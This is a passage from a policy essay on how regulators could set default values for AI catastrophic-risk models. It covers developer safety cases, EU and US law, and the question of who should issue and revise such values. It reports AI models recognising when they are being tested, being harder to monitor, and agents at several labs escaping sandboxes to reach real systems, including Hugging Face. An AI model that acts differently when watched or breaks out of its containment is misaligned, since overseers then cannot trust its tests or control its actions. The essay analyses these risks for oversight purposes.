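If only 1 missed attack in a billion leads to a catastrophe, the answer is 0.000003. AISI's rate is the only measured number in either calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on the invented numbers.

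OpenAI's largest data set comes closest to being evidence about m. The company had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulated workspace, and the company's monitor flagged no action as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 per task. But all the results come from one model, so if that model would act on such a plan only when it had a better opportunity, they are all misleading in the same way. The bound also holds only if the monitor would have recognised such a plan, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

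A regulator therefore can't determine from the 2026 evidence whether the default for m should be 0.03 or 0.3. The evidence does give the regulator grounds to start at 1 and to refuse credit for good behaviour in tests that the model recognised. A developer's promise that its agents will stay inside a test environment also needs independent checking, because over a few months, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real systems.

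## Issuing and revising default values for AI

A schedule that starts the probability that an AI system has hostile aims at 1 and lowers it as evidence comes in is useful only if someone has the authority to issue it. So far, lawmakers have mostly let developers choose their own numbers and asked them to publish how they chose them.

### What the law leaves to developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of control. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on its meaning. A developer that signs the code therefore chooses its own method. It also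 estimates the probability and severity of each risk itself, and may do so in words instead of numbers. It writes its own acceptance criteria, mainly as levels of model capability, and decides how large a safety margin to add.

The European Commission can issue common rules for assessing systemic risk if its AI Office finds the code inadequate, and those rules might include a required value for the number of attempted attacks. But the Commission accepted the code as adequate in August 2025.

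The Act does contain one default value, which helps decide which models the strictest rules cover. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to fall under those rules. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can change the figure without a new Act.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess whether a model has reached one. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It describes the risk of such an incident only as "material", without giving a probability. One developer could treat a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year as immaterial while another set the threshold at 1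 in a million, and both could plausibly comply by publishing their frameworks and following them. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law does not let any agency prescribe an input to the risk assessment.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 and requires much the same disclosures. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator. That office would be well suited to develop common default values, but the law sets none.

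Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could have required developers to assume a particular attack frequency, but developers could have picked the most lenient certifier.

### Safety cases from the developers

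OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

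The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover deployment. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that automatically pause a run. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further headings on dissent, approval by senior leaders and remaining risk. Neither account mentions a probability of harm.

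A blocking threshold is easier to check than an estimate of risk, but someone still has to choose it. Given Apollo's figures of 41% to 51%, GPT-6 Astra would have passed a 60% threshold and failed a 30% one. To choose between them, a developer needs some idea of how much test awareness adds to the risk, and a developer under commercial pressure would prefer 60%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo, which will place six people in the company for four months. They will examine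 whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Answers to those questions would be close to the evidence that could earn a developer a lower value for m. But the terms are weaker than a regulator would want. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A regulator with legal powers could solve the publication problem by demanding the unredacted report, but that would not give Apollo employee-level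 access.

### Who should issue the values

The 22 experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues did not settle who should build risk models and who should check them. Some thought developers should have to build at least the baseline model, which outside evaluators could challenge or extend with their own information. Others put more weight on independent verification bodies. One caution was that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Touzet and colleagues sketch a compatible arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and the regulator compares the result with its threshold.

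Default values can serve several developers only if the developers' models share some factors. If one developer estimates the number of attempted attacks per year and another estimates the number of active groups, a default for attempted attacks is no use to the second. Whoever issues the values therefore has to prescribe the main factors too.

A regulator can impose rules on developers and demand their data, but it may lack intelligence about attackers. The EU's AI Office, for example, can require documents from companies, but the member states run the intelligence services. Governments can share judgments about attackers without revealing the intelligence sources behind them. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as a semi-quantitative method, rates the likelihood of threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Each rating corresponds to a probability range,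 such as 1% to 5%, and a regulator could use the top of the range as its default.

Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), see models before release, can handle classified material, and can work quickly because they do not write binding rules. But where testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry concern that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes similar doubts to people planning an industry body that might do some of the same testing, so they have a stake in how CAISI is judged.

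That body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* expect it to launch by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

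The companies are modeling the new authority on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA has to submit most of its rules to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, for approval. Without a similar check, applicants would be setting the authority's default values among themselves. A default would stop one developer from undercutting the others, but they would all benefit if it were low. It might also not cover some important developers, since 李 reports that Meta and many makers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

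An independent panel would be less exposed to the companies' interests. Workshop participants were drawn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together the results of many independent models. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC's need for consensus has made it vulnerable to governments that prefer low estimates. It is also slow, and its last full assessment took about eight years. A panel of ten people with security clearance could work much faster, but fewer people would have reason to trust it.

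| Issuer | Intelligence on attackers | Company data | Independence from developers | Legal authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | If security agencies share it | Can demand it | Good, if it resists lobbying | Yes | Slow |
| Government testing institute | Often good | Depends on cooperation | Weaker where access is voluntary | Usually none | Fast |
| Industry standards body | Little | Good, from its members | Poor | Over members at most | Fairly fast |
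| Independent panel | Only with clearance | Whatever others provide | Good, if developers do not choose the members | None | Depends on its size |

Dividing the work is probably best. A small panel could estimate the range for each shared factor, using intelligence and the testing institute's measurements. The regulator could then choose a value from the range and give it legal force. The industry body could write the test procedures, because developers' experience is most useful there and a regulator can check what they propose.

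In the United States, this would take a new law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed five elements as a minimum for legislation.

### How quickly a value goes out of date

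METR, another of OpenAI's four assessors, measures the longest tasks that AI models can complete half the time, by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 131 days on data since 2023, and every 89 days on data since 2024. Suppose a regulator publishes an uplift value that it considers valid until the task length reaches some multiple of today's. The value then lasts for

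doubling time × log₂(multiple)

| Value is valid up to | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's task length | 131 days | 89 days |
| Three times | 208 days | 141 days |
| Ten times | 435 days | 296 days |

If a regulator needs 18 months to propose a rule, take comments and issue the final version, the task length grows about 18-fold in that time at the slower rate and about 71-fold at the faster one. A default value based on the models available when work began would be out of date before it took effect.

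Task length is only a rough guide to risk. METR measures it mostly on software tasks, and a model that can do much longer software tasks may add little to a biological attack, or may provide the one step attackers were missing. Task length could also start to grow faster or slower, and ability can jump from one model to the next, as it did on AISI's simulated network.

Values for attackers and targets may last longer. If the number of capable groups grows by 10% a year, a default set at three times the current number will be high enough for more than 11 years. The number of hospitals or power stations changes even more slowly. This applies only to the baseline without AI, because a model that makes attacks easier may also attract new attackers. The baseline can also rise suddenly, for example when a war begins.

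A regulator can keep a default value for model ability usable for longer by publishing a rule instead of a single number. It could set c at 0.01 for a model that always fails a certain test, 0.1 for one that sometimes passes and 1 for one that usually passes. A more capable model would get a higher value without a new decision by the regulator. The rule would stop distinguishing between models once most models usually passed the test, so the regulator would need a harder test ready by then.

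### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date makes the regulator review a default value even without a major event. The rule must also specify what applies after the value expires. If developers could then use their own estimates, they would gain by delaying the regulator's review. If a more cautious value applied automatically, they would have a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

In the misuse example, s × (u − 1) could be at most 0.01. If the default uplift rises from 1.4 to 2.62 on expiry, the largest permitted share of attackers who get past the safeguards falls from 2.5% to 0.62%. A developer with 300 clean tests can claim a share of 1%, so its application would pass the day before expiry but fail the day after. This gives the developer a reason to hand over data that would help the regulator finish on time. If only the regulator is late, a short extension would be fairer.

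Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that updates should depend more on changes in the evidence than on a schedule. Jackson and colleagues' examples of such changes are a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new capability test and the failure of a central assumption.

The regulator needs a list of its assumptions to notice when one has failed. Jackson and colleagues describe a system that records the evidence and confidence behind each number. Analysts would then watch threat reports, incident databases and developers' usage logs for signs that an assumption no longer holds. Before July 2026, for instance, a default for f might have assumed that a sandbox, or sealed test environment, contains a model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely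 on sandboxing alone and that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. A regulator with that assumption on its list could have immediately identified every safety case that depended on it.

The regulator should also decide in advance how far one event will move a value. Suppose the default for successful attacks without AI is 0.01 per year, and an attack succeeds three years later. If the regulator gave its default the same weight as one attack observed in 100 years, the new value is

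(1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 3) = 0.019

If it gave the default only the weight of a tenth of an attack in ten years, the new value is

(0.1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.085

Both regulators start at 0.01, but the first roughly doubles its value and the second raises its own more than eightfold. If a regulator publishes the weight it gives its default value along with the value itself, it will not have to negotiate its response in the weeks after an attack.

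The regulator could also apply a revised value to models already in use when their developers next update their safety documents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. Applying a revised value later does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. For such a model, the regulator should use the value it expects to need several years later.

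### When a government rejects cautious assumptions

Defaults can also change because a new government wants less caution. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lets federal agencies use highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only when the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant to the decision.

One of the order's examples is an estimate of how many endangered right whales die in lobster gear. The National Marine Fisheries Service had used pessimistic values because it believed it had to give the species the benefit of the doubt. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that the Endangered Species Act contains no such requirement. A regulator that wants cautious defaults should therefore look for support in its statute, because a court or a later president may otherwise remove them.

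A second order, signed on the same day, instructed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the radiation equivalent of EPA's straight-line assumption for chemicals. A common estimate is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. The US limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year from a licensed site, which gives

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If radiation were harmless below 100 millisieverts, the risk from that dose would be zero.

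In 2021 the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model, because it found too little evidence for an alternative. Two years later, David Richardson and colleagues published a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers and found no sign that radiation does less harm per unit of dose at low doses. The order nevertheless called the model flawed and gave the NRC 18 months to issue final rules.

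An elected government may reasonably decide that strict radiation limits cost too much, especially if they cause more harmful fuels to replace nuclear power. It can then raise the dose limit, which lets the public see how much extra risk they are accepting. Replacing the risk model instead would lower the calculated risk without making anyone safer.

A US regulator that set m to 1 for AI could expect a similar challenge. Read as a prediction, that value means that every new model has hostile aims, which is highly unlikely. The regulator would have to explain that the value is a test condition, like the borehole at Yucca Mountain, and that developers can lower it with evidence. That defence would be much stronger if Congress had written the condition into law and left the regulator to decide what evidence justifies a lower value.
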